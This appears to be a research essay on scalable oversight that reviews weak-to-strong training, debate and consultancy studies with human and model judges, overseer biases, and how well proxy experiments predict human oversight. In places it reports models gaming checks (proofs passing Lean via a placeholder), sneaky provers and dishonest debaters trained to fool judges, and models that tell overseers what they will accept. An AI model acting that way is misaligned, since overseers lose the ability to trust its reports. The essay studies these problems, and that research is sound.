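Future students may instead need less from their overseers if truth keeps becoming more salient as models improve. Prompting worked far better in larger models, and ICM matched training on true labels on the misconceptions test with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but not with the 8-billion one. But human beliefs may become more salient too, and naive training on human labels rewards the student for reporting them.

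PGR could hide the problem, because it rises when the strong ceiling is too low. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling intuitively as everything the strong model knows, but ordinary training on true labels may not bring out latent knowledge.

Models now produce mathematics that no person had written down, so their abilities extend beyond the answers in their training text. This makes the worry about latent knowledge more concrete, but it does not show how much of that knowledge a model has before it starts on a problem. A model may find a proof only after a long search, and before then there may be nothing inside it that a weak supervisor could elicit about whether the theorem is true. The standards for a valid proof are also well covered in human writing, even when the theorem is new.

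When a computer can check each step of a proof, it doesn't matter whether the model was trying to be truthful or just to pass the check. An overseer who asks whether a plan is safe has no such check and must rely on the model's judgment, and a model that is excellent at proofs might still give whatever answer the overseer is likely to accept. Researchers could study part of this problem by collecting mathematical statements that were settled only after a model's training ended and asking the model whether each is true, without asking for a proof. A smaller model would supervise the larger one with flawed labels for some of the statements, and researchers would test whether the larger model's verdicts on the rest were more accurate than the smaller model's.

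## Experiments with human overseers

Studies with human overseers are the closest available test of how well stand-in overseers predict real oversight. If experiments with a small model as the overseer don't predict the results of these studies, they are unlikely to predict what happens in a harder case.

Results from model judges can match results from human judges on which oversight method works better, on how much better it works, or on which questions the judges get wrong. Matching on individual questions matters most when developers train a system on the model judge's verdicts.

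### People with a chatbot

In the first sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues had each participant answer 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chatbot and another 100 alone. Participants could question the chatbot however they liked before answering. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| | Specialist exams | Short stories, five-minute limit |
|---|---:|---:|
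| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model with its best-rated reasoning out of 20 attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored about 10 points above the model's own best score on both tasks. Participants said that they trusted its facts but not its long chains of reasoning, and that they often restarted the conversation to check whether its answers were consistent.

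These results come from only four people per task. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of superhuman work could expect. The feedback probably helped only a little, since accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

The participants' confidence is more worrying. It rose from 54 percent without the model to 80 percent with it on the exam questions. On 84 of the 100 questions, the combined vote reached the scale's maximum confidence, 99 percent, but only 81 percent of those answers were correct.

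### Debates with human judges

Two experiments in 2022 found that debate did not help human judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text tried to write a convincing argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments, and judges still performed about the same as without any arguments.

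A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with longer debates. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges, so people stood in for the strong AI system as well as the overseer. Only the debaters could read the story, but the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

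Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, in which a single person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Debates were also shorter, at 68 percent of the length of consultancies. The stories were fiction, so judges could rarely guess the answer in advance. In 91 percent of debates they started between 45 and 55 percent confident in each answer, so debate also did much better than guessing.

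Judges' freedom to continue the debate may explain part of the difference from the earlier studies. A third of their mistakes in debates came when they stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, which gave the debaters no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. But Michael and colleagues also used skilled debaters and told judges the correct answer after every session, so their study can't show which change mattered.

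When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they had not found the right prompt. They also introduced consultancy and the AI debaters partway through the study, so the conditions were not perfectly matched. Still, the same kind of judge gave different results with different debaters, so a proxy experiment can mislead because of the model being supervised, even if the proxy overseer closely matches people.

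In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which stronger debaters would probably do less often. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which stronger consultants would probably do more often.

### The same methods with human and model judges

Three studies have tested debate and consultancy with both human and model judges, which makes them the most direct evidence on predictive validity.

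Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they could not read. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers. GPT-4 Turbo argued each side, and a model selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without any arguments, 78 percent with consultancy and 88 percent with debate. Model judges were right 48, 54 and 76 percent of the time in the same three conditions.

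The three conditions ranked in the same order for the models as for people. Both the models and people gained 28 points from debate compared with no arguments, but the models gained only 6 points from consultancy, whereas people gained 18. A researcher with only the model judges would have expected debate to beat consultancy by 22 points, more than twice the 10-point gap for people.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested human judges on COVID-19, a subject on which they had strong opinions. The judges, 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, assessed specific claims, such as whether homemade masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o made the arguments and had access to reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies.

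Debate produced higher accuracy than consultancy, by 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7 among sceptics. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, so the difference comes from consultancy, which lowered accuracy in the mainstream group and raised it among the sceptics. When a consultant argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge kept that answer only 49 percent of the time.

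*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the three experiments, with 507 people. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and balanced the participants so that about half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each person saw one session, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy.

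The table compares accuracy after each method, in rounded percentages. The differences come from the unrounded figures.

| Study | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 88 | 78 | 10 |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 52 | 19 |
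| Carro and colleagues | People | 58 | 49 | 9 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 77 | 2 |

Debate beat consultancy in every row. This is a fairly easy test for a proxy, because one that ranked the two methods at random would be right half the time, and consultancy is a weak competitor. Debate's advantage was close to 10 points with people in all three studies, as it was with the human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues, but it ranged from 2 to 22 points with models.

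The human result is less reliable than it looks. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, which gives the 9-point difference a 95 percent confidence interval of about −6 to 24 points. The debate group also started well below 50 percent. If some of those people had guessed badly, changing their answers at random would have raised their score, so the 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate.

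The paper's title also draws a stronger contrast than its evidence supports. Most of the commercial models already got 85 to 93 percent of the answers right, presumably because the facts were in their training data, so they had little room to improve. Debate still raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.068), and that of the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

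Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each subject, which brought their initial accuracy close to people's. With debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.3 to 60.1 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 52.3 to 50.8. Gemini showed the same benefit from debate as people did, but a researcher using Claude as the proxy would have missed it. Neither result cleanly tests whether debate corrects a belief, because the prompt told the model to argue from its assigned belief but to revise it for good reasons. A change of answer may only reflect how the model balanced those two instructions.

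The same study compared ways of combining several judges' answers. A vote weighted by confidence gave the highest final accuracy both for people and for panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. With this vote, debate raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent for people, but only from 52.5 to 55.3 percent for the model, a gain small enough to be noise. The model's results again predicted which method would work best for people, but were a poor guide to how much it would help.

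Ratings of debate speeches show a similar pattern, though there are no correct answers to check them against. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models rate 631 speeches from 1 to 5 and compared their scores with those of 15 people per speech. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written ones. Qwen-72B got the order right but exaggerated the gap between good and bad speeches. It and the human raters both gave human debaters' speeches about 4 on average, but it gave those by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

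### Agreement on particular questions

Rahman and colleagues also gave model judges the same claims and the same form of assistance that people had received, and counted how often people and models reached the same verdict. After debates, people and ordinary GPT-4o agreed 67.9 percent of the time. Both were right on about 70 percent of claims, so they would have agreed on about 58 percent even if their mistakes were unrelated. Their error consistency, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical mistakes, was therefore about 0.24. People and GPT-4o often erred on different claims, even though their accuracy was nearly the same.

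The researchers tried to make GPT-4o more like particular people by giving it their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, this raised its accuracy to 77 or 78 percent but left its agreement with people at 66.1 percent. A more accurate judge would agree with people more often by chance, so with agreement unchanged, error consistency falls to roughly 0.13. The descriptions seem to have made GPT-4o a better judge without making it a better imitation of the people described. Rahman and colleagues present the higher accuracy as promising for automated oversight. It may be, but it is a defect in a model meant to stand in for human overseers.

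In consultancies, the same descriptions did raise agreement, from 52.2 to 64.7 percent. How well a model matches a person therefore depends on the oversight method, so researchers would need to check the match separately for each method.

None of these studies trained a student on the two sets of verdicts, so they can't show how much the different mistakes would matter after training.

### When people defer

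Debate experiments usually make the AI's advice wrong half the time, so trusting it blindly is no more accurate than guessing. Real systems are mostly right, which gives people a good reason to trust them. Oversight can then be made worse by automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to contrary evidence, and by confirmation bias, the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

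*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people who knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The first study gave 192 people four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, the model was right on three of the four. Participants answered once, questioned the model freely, and answered again. Half also read model-written arguments for both options.

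People's accuracy improved from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting the model's direct answer every time. Those who read both arguments reached 73 percent and the others 69, a difference too small to establish an overall benefit. The arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This result matters most for oversight, since an overseer is of little use when the model is already right, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, so it needs to be repeated.

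People moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. In 72 conversations, someone reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, the person caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several exchanges. Recchia and colleagues point out that catching contradictions would not work against a model that lies consistently or sincerely holds a coherent false belief.

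The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer and argument, revised their estimate, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half the participants also received a list GPT-4 had written of things to check about its own answer. GPT-4 was again right 75 percent of the time.

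The list did not help. People who had it scored 73 percent and those without it 74, perhaps because many of the suggested checks were not useful. Experts thought only about 40 percent of them were likely to be. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer.

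Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people who found support for one of GPT-4's claims became more confident in its conclusion, even though the mistake might have been elsewhere in the argument. Alternatively, the easily available evidence on the questions GPT-4 got wrong may mislead people too. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether people who had never seen GPT-4's answer also moved towards the wrong option on those questions.

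Another ten people worked without AI, and their average was also 73 percent. Seeing GPT-4's answer therefore did little to improve average accuracy, but it may have made individual scores more alike. Their standard deviation was 12 points in the group without AI and 4 to 6 points in the others. Two of the ten scored 88 and 90 percent, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The comparison is rough, because the group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

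If overseers tend to accept the same answers from a model, they will also tend to make the same mistakes. A small model that judges without seeing the stronger model's answer would not reproduce this pattern, however accurate it was.

### Why the advantage shrinks as models improve

The people in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues beat their model, while those in the first study by Recchia and colleagues did not. To find out why, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from Bowman's experiment. On the exam questions, people who reached the right answer sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to have led to the right answer more often.

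They suggest that people often followed a simpler strategy, which was to answer when they knew the answer and otherwise defer to the model. A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose people know the answer to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share a of all questions, whether or not people know the answer. Then the team's accuracy is

a + k(1 − a).

The second term is the gain over the model alone, and it comes entirely from questions that people know and the model gets wrong. If people either knew the answer or guessed among the exam's four options, their unaided accuracy of 57.2 percent implies that k was about 0.43. The model's direct accuracy was also 57.2 percent, so the formula gives 75.6 percent for the team, compared with the actual 75.4 percent.

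Such a close match is partly luck. The formula assumes that people can tell what they know and that the questions they find hard differ from those the model finds hard. People could also get better answers from the model than it gave when asked directly. On the stories, the formula gives 72.0 percent, almost 5 points below the actual score, so people must have done more there than the formula assumes. Many asked the model for quotations and checked these against the text. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on this task.

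The reanalysis has an obvious weakness because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. It does not prove that people deferred to the model or that questioning it was useless, but it does show that the exam result can be explained without any special skill at evaluating the model.

With k at 0.43 and a model that is right 95 percent of the time, the gain falls from 18 points to about 2. The gain falls to zero once the model correctly answers every question its overseers can answer, even if it still makes many mistakes on others. Scalable oversight is meant to handle this situation, but the strategy offers no protection because people would defer to the model on every question they could not answer themselves.

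Small-model overseers can produce the same misleading gain if they have information the stronger model lacks. Researchers could detect this by scoring the overseer separately on questions it can answer alone and questions it cannot. An improvement on the second group, beyond what the overseer would gain by deferring to the stronger model, is much better evidence of oversight.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the AAAI conference, cautions that the null results are little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight beyond the simple methods tested. The experiments provide a demanding baseline, which is consulting a modern frontier model that gives its own best answer. Debate has beaten consultants assigned to be wrong half the time, but Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges in which any method beat this baseline.

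### How far these studies are from the target

Sessions in the COVID-19 study lasted about 11 minutes, and people in the first study by Recchia and colleagues spent about 7 minutes on each question. Someone who supervises a system for months might learn its habits, or might stop paying attention. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that almost all the work auditors see may be fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for rare failures. In the debate experiments, by contrast, one of the two answers was always wrong.

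Most participants were paid non-experts recruited online, but an AI developer could hire specialists, train them for weeks and keep the best. Two of the ten people Bowman and colleagues recruited outperformed the model unaided, and the best of the ten freelancers who worked without AI did far better than average. A proxy that matches the typical paid participant may therefore be a poor match for the people a developer would choose.

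Researchers had to choose questions that someone could already answer, and most of these questions had only two answer options. People who judge well when their only disadvantage is not having the text may still fail when they have the whole text but can't follow the argument.

No one trained the AI debaters on the verdicts of these human judges. At most, researchers selected the most persuasive of several drafts, which Khan and colleagues did using a model to predict persuasiveness. UK AISI notes that in earlier human studies at OpenAI, dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to locate. Researchers proposed letting debaters cross-examine one another to deal with the ambiguity, but the later experiment by Michael and colleagues left this out. A model trained at length to win might rediscover both tactics.

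### Designing debate for judges who make mistakes

No one expects human judges to be free of systematic error, so debate might have to work despite it. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, one of the original proposers of debate, outlined a version that tolerates a limited share of mistakes without requiring anyone to know where they are.

Theoretical work on debate treats the human judge as an oracle, H, which the protocol consults on small questions to settle a large one. Irving's assumption is that

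Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ.

Here μ is a distribution of questions and ε is the largest share of them that people get wrong. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may also choose a set of questions and change the human answers to anything he likes, as long as the set makes up no more than ε of μ. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any human mistakes within that limit.

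Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob may overrule the judge on 100 of them. If Alice's case that a program is safe depends on a single answer, Bob will overrule that answer and win. She needs enough separate support that her case still holds whichever 100 answers he overrules. The rule guards against accepting false claims, but it also leads to rejecting some true ones.

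Irving pointed out a difficulty with μ. People might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters will not ask normal questions. If half the questions in their debates come from that 1 percent, the judge will be wrong half the time. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still be assuming that people are rarely wrong on them.

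Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to discussions of AI alignment, raised two objections. One is that the rule may let Bob overrule too many questions. Usually only a tiny fraction of all questions are relevant to a particular claim, so Bob could overrule every relevant one and stay within his limit. In the example above, if only 60 of the 10,000 questions bear on the program's safety, Alice cannot win even when the program is safe.

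Dai also objected that no one can check ε by experiment where there are no true answers to compare with the human ones. Irving offered two partial remedies. In some cases, people can get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and time, and can use these answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. In other cases, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what still allows useful progress rather than by what is safe.

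The first remedy resembles the use of experts in sandwiching, and it works only if extra effort brings people closer to the truth. Extra effort doesn't always do so, since 20 more minutes of research left the freelancers more confident in wrong answers. An estimate of ε from expert teams would therefore be more credible if the teams had not seen the AI's answer and if separate teams using different sources reached the same verdict. Even then, a mistake that all the experts share would not show up in the estimate.

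## Which proxy results should carry over

In the debate studies, results with model judges correctly predicted that debate would beat consultancy for human judges, but poorly predicted by how much. The same experiment can therefore support one conclusion about human oversight and not another, so researchers have to decide what they want to conclude from a proxy result before they grade it.

### Five kinds of claim

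Most conclusions from proxy experiments are claims that something is possible, that one method beats another, that an effect has a certain size, that a particular mechanism is at work, or that a method fails. Each type of claim needs a different kind of validity, and medicine has a cautionary example for each.

| Claim | Validity it needs | Medical precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | Internal validity, and some reason to think the target is not an exception | Aflatoxin caused cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, so researchers needed human tissue to decide which animal to believe |
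| One method beats another | Predictive validity for rankings | Four treatments with unusually many positive animal studies all failed or gave unclear results in people |
| An effect has a given size | Predictive validity for sizes | Amino acid supplements lowered blood pressure in pregnancy six times as much in animals as in people |
| A mechanism operates | Construct validity | Heart drugs suppressed extra beats as intended, but also killed patients through a mechanism nobody had suspected |
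| A method fails | Predictive validity with few false negatives | Steroids before a premature birth save babies, but seemed to raise deaths in sheep |

A proxy needs the least similarity to human overseers when the claim is only that something is possible. When a student model outperforms its weak supervisor, this shows that a trained network need not reproduce the flaws in its labels. That holds whether or not the supervisor resembles a person, but it shows only that a student trained on human labels could also avoid reproducing their flaws.

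The most encouraging evidence outside debate that the direction of an effect carries over from model overseers to human ones comes from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They alternated between training a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems and training a smaller model, the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. The prover was rewarded most for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role, and with wrong solutions in its sneaky role. As training went on, people checking solutions under a time limit judged the helpful ones more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately.

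The small verifier therefore predicted the direction of both changes in people, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues. But they used the true answers throughout training, and most adults could solve school mathematics problems given enough time. The experiment doesn't show whether a small verifier can also predict which arguments people will accept when they can't do the work themselves.

Claims about the size of an effect have carried over least reliably, as the debate studies showed. Claims about mechanisms might carry over better, but only if someone tests for the mechanism with human overseers too, for instance by checking whether larger student models also copy fewer human mistakes.

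### A grading procedure

The following procedure is a proposal based on the validity criteria and the medical record.

1. State the claim in one sentence, with its type and its target. People supervising current models on checkable tasks are one target, and people overseeing superhuman AI are another, so each claim gets two grades.
2. Check that the experiment supports the claim about the models themselves. If the researchers needed the true answers to choose the method or stop training, someone should repeat the experiment without them.
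3. List the known differences between proxy and target. For each, note whether it makes the claim look better supported than it is, makes it look worse supported, or could do either.
4. Look for a test of the same claim with people, on the most similar task available.
5. Give the claim a grade no higher than its weakest step allows.

A claim is *strong* if several independent studies with people support it and no known difference could overturn it. It is *moderate* if there is some evidence from people, or if every known difference makes the conclusion more likely to hold. It is *weak* if the only evidence comes from models and the differences could change the conclusion. The grade is *none* if the experiment doesn't support the claim even for models, if nobody has a relevant positive result, or if other evidence contradicts it.

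These grades are judgments, and two careful people could disagree about them, but written lists at least let them see where they disagree. A short list in step 3 should count against a claim if nobody has looked hard for differences, so someone other than the original researchers should try to extend it.

### When failure in the easier case counts

People often argue that failures transfer better than successes because experiments with small models are easier than the real problem. A method that fails in these experiments is therefore unlikely to work on the real problem, but success in them doesn't rule out failure later.

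The argument can be made exact. Let d be a list of difficulties, such as how easily the student can copy its overseer's errors and how hard its knowledge is to elicit. Let S(d) be how well a method works. If more of any difficulty never improves the result, and the target is at least as difficult as the proxy in every respect, then

S(target) ≤ S(proxy).

If every difficulty is at least as large in the target as in the proxy, a method that falls short in the proxy must also fall short in the target. This no longer follows if even one difficulty is smaller in the target.

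Pretraining leakage and current students' difficulty in imitating small models probably make the proxy easier, but the limited ability of small models often makes it harder. In the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, AI agents tried ideas involving reinforcement learning or in-context learning (giving a model examples in its prompt instead of retraining it), and these mostly failed. The researchers blamed the limited capabilities of their small models and thought the same ideas might work on more capable ones.

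Older results show such reversals directly. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, five-example prompting and the confidence loss both helped mainly with the largest models. A researcher with access only to the smaller student models would have dropped the confidence loss, which turned out to be the best method on language tasks.

The other assumption, that more difficulty never helps, can also fail. Widening the gap between supervisor and student, which seems to make the problem harder, raised PGR on language tasks but lowered it on chess.

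Researchers can therefore make two checks before treating a failure as bad news for human oversight. First, they can test, in the same experiment, a method already known to help people. If that method fails too, the experiment could not have detected a useful one. Second, they can repeat the test with more capable models. A failure that shrinks as the models become more capable was probably due to using small models, while one that persists or worsens deserves more weight.

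### Three results, graded

The confidence loss has good internal validity, since its largest gain came on a model that the researchers had held out from tuning. Similar methods exist in semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, partly by reinforcing its own confident guesses, and Burns and colleagues cite strong results there. Other researchers have since developed the idea. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* describes an adaptive version that changes the balance between the two parts of the loss during training.

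Most of the known differences make the method look too good. Its benefit nearly vanished when the student could easily copy its supervisor. The datasets also had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the truth was probably salient. Burns and colleagues did not use this loss to train students on human overseers' labels. Some evidence from people does support the broader idea that a student can gain by relying on its own judgment. The Llama model trained on its own labels for chatbot preferences did slightly better than one trained on crowdsourced human labels.

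In reward modelling, naive training recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The result would probably be worse with superhuman systems, because imitation would be easier and there would be less leakage. In the study with human evaluators, they approved more of a model's programs after the model was trained, although hardly more were correct. These results support the narrow conclusion that naive training on overseers' preferences will not be enough.

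It does not follow that weak supervision cannot produce a good reward model. When Burns and colleagues combined generative fine-tuning with stopping at the best moment, PGR rose to between 0.3 and 0.4. They needed the true answers to find that moment, so this was not a usable method, but it showed that the student could do better. The AI agents later reached a PGR of 0.97 on different preference data, but only after a great deal of feedback.

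Part of the original gap may also be an artefact of using people's preferences as the "true answers". The strong ceiling model may have gained some of its score by learning the annotators' tastes. A small supervisor might not pass those tastes on, and they would not matter if the goal were to learn which response is actually better.

The most direct evidence is for debate's advantage over a single adviser, which several studies tested with people. But the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, one study found no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing, and nobody had trained the debaters at length against human judges. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) also argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that existing debate experiments do not generalise to other oversight methods. They propose scoring every method by how much it favours an agent that tells the truth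 over one that deceives. Such a score is closer to what developers need from a training signal than the judge's accuracy with one fixed set of arguments.

| Claim | People supervising current models on checkable tasks | People overseeing superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| A student can gain by overruling its supervisor | Moderate | Weak |
| The confidence loss beats naive training | Weak | Weak |
| The confidence loss recovers about 80 percent of the gap | None | None |
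| Naive training on preferences leaves much of the gap | Moderate | Moderate |
| Weak supervision cannot produce a good reward model | None | None |
| Debate beats an adviser who is wrong half the time | Moderate | Weak |
| Debate beats a model giving its own best answer | None | None |

### A validation design

Because the problem of overseeing superhuman AI does not exist yet, Burns and colleagues advised researchers to make their experiments more like it, list the assumptions behind each result, vary those assumptions to see whether the result holds, and repeat the work as they learn what future models are like. They also advised against techniques that depend on assumptions likely to fail later. This is partly why they preferred fine-tuning to prompting, which encourages a model to predict what people would write.

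They also listed assumptions behind their plan, including that pretrained models will not already be pursuing hidden goals, that the desired concept will come naturally to future models, and that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. They suggested a gap of perhaps 10,000-fold in effective computing power. Researchers can test some of these assumptions now, for example with the following validation experiment.

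- *Supervisors.* Use at least four sets of labels with the same accuracy: from an ordinary small model, from a model trained on different data, from a model trained to imitate human verdicts, and from true answers with some flipped at random. If a method's ranking changes between them, it depends on the pattern of errors.
- *People.* Collect human labels on the same questions, and fix the number of people, the instructions and the analysis before seeing any results.
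- *Data.* Develop the methods on some datasets and run them once on others that nobody has used for tuning, including at least one from a different subject.
- *Capability gaps.* Keep the supervisors fixed and train students of several sizes, to see whether the results with models and people move apart as the gap grows.
- *Methods.* Include a few, chosen at random, that failed with small models, to catch false negatives.

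Before anyone analyses the human results, the researchers should publish which method in each pair the small-model results predict will do better, and by how much.

For studies with human participants, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts standards from medicine, psychology and other fields into 33 guidelines. Under these guidelines, researchers should keep the model version fixed during the study, watch for participants who secretly use other AI tools, and state which people, tasks and systems their conclusions cover. The guidelines also set a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims.

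That threshold requires more judgments. Suppose a researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a method that gives judges 80 percent accuracy and one that gives them 70 percent. Each method needs about 490 independent judgments at a threshold of 0.005, compared with about 290 at the usual 0.05. If each person makes many judgments, the researcher needs more judgments in total, because one person's judgments are not independent.

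Researchers use small models mainly for speed, so a validation slow enough to remove that advantage would defeat the purpose. In the study by Wen and colleagues, each training run took less than two hours, and the whole automated search cost about $18,000. Having people label 5,000 questions at five minutes each would take about 420 hours and, at $40 an hour, cost roughly $17,000, about as much as the search. Recruiting and training them would add weeks.

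The amount of new human judging needed depends on the type of oversight. In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers can train any number of students on the same stored human labels, although they should hold some labels back to avoid tuning methods to one group's habits. In a debate experiment, each new version produces different arguments, so people have to judge again. It therefore seems sensible to search for methods with small models and occasionally check the results with people, more often for debate than for weak-to-strong training, and again after any major change in how developers train models.

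### Machine-checked mathematics as a test of people

All the human studies so far used questions that some person could answer. AI-written mathematics offers a way around this limit. A proof assistant such as Lean checks that every step of a proof written as computer code follows from the rules of logic. Researchers could give people AI-written proofs in ordinary language, ask which are correct, and score the answers against Lean's results. They could then give the same proofs to small models and see whether the models' judgments predict which proofs fool people and which kinds of help improve human judgment.

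No one appears to have published this experiment, although several projects come close. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), about 30 expert referees graded 39 AI solutions to research-level problems, with two or three referees per solution. The project treated the referees' verdicts as correct, so it could not measure how often they were wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned some of these solutions into a test for AI graders, keeping only those on which the referees agreed. If all the referees of a proof made the same mistake, the test would still count their verdict as correct.

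Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) provide the most suitable material in *LeanPRM*. They asked a model to prove theorems in ordinary language and write a Lean version of each step, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. This gave them 10,634 proofs with a label for every step. The model was always trying to produce a correct proof, so its errors are genuine, unlike those of a debater told to defend the wrong answer. But only AI systems have judged these proofs. In *LeanSide* (2026), students judged whether Lean-backed feedback on their own proofs was accurate. They relied mostly on their mathematical knowledge, particularly when a step was easy to check.

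People have also reviewed important AI results that Lean had accepted. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 and found no confirmed error in any main result. One early audit had reported an error because text-extraction software dropped a bar over a symbol, turning a probability of failure into one of success. For another result, one reviewer asked for minor revisions and a second for major ones. These assessments can reveal false alarms, but they give little evidence of how often people miss errors, because none of the ten results is known to be wrong.

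A proper test needs wrong proofs as well as right ones, and the wrong ones are difficult to label because Lean can reject a sound argument when the code is faulty. In an audit by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, an AI judge disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. They then removed the proofs whose first failure seemed to come from the code. Even in the two most common types of mathematical error they kept, the judge rated 13 of 30 flagged steps as sound.

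Mislabelled proofs would make people's scores understate their ability. If a test has 100 proofs labelled correct and 100 labelled incorrect, but 30 of the second group are sound, a perfect judge would score 85 percent. Four leading AI models all disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of the 200 proofs in the *LeanPRM* test set, which could reflect a shared weakness, faulty labels or both. A safer source of wrong proofs would be arguments for statements proved false in Lean, or arguments with a step that a counterexample refutes.

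Accepted proofs need checking too. Lean confirms the formal statement, which may differ in meaning from the theorem in ordinary language. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled, because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Experts would therefore have to confirm that each formal proof is complete and matches the text people read.

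With those precautions, researchers could do what earlier human studies could not and widen the capability gap, using stronger provers and harder theorems, while still having true answers to check against. They could also compare the cues that people and small models use. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) observes that experienced mathematicians often sense a bad proof by its "smell" before checking the steps. This may work less well on AI proofs. The First Proof referees found that the AI solutions tended to detail routine steps and skim the hardest ones, and sometimes cited papers for results that weren't in them.

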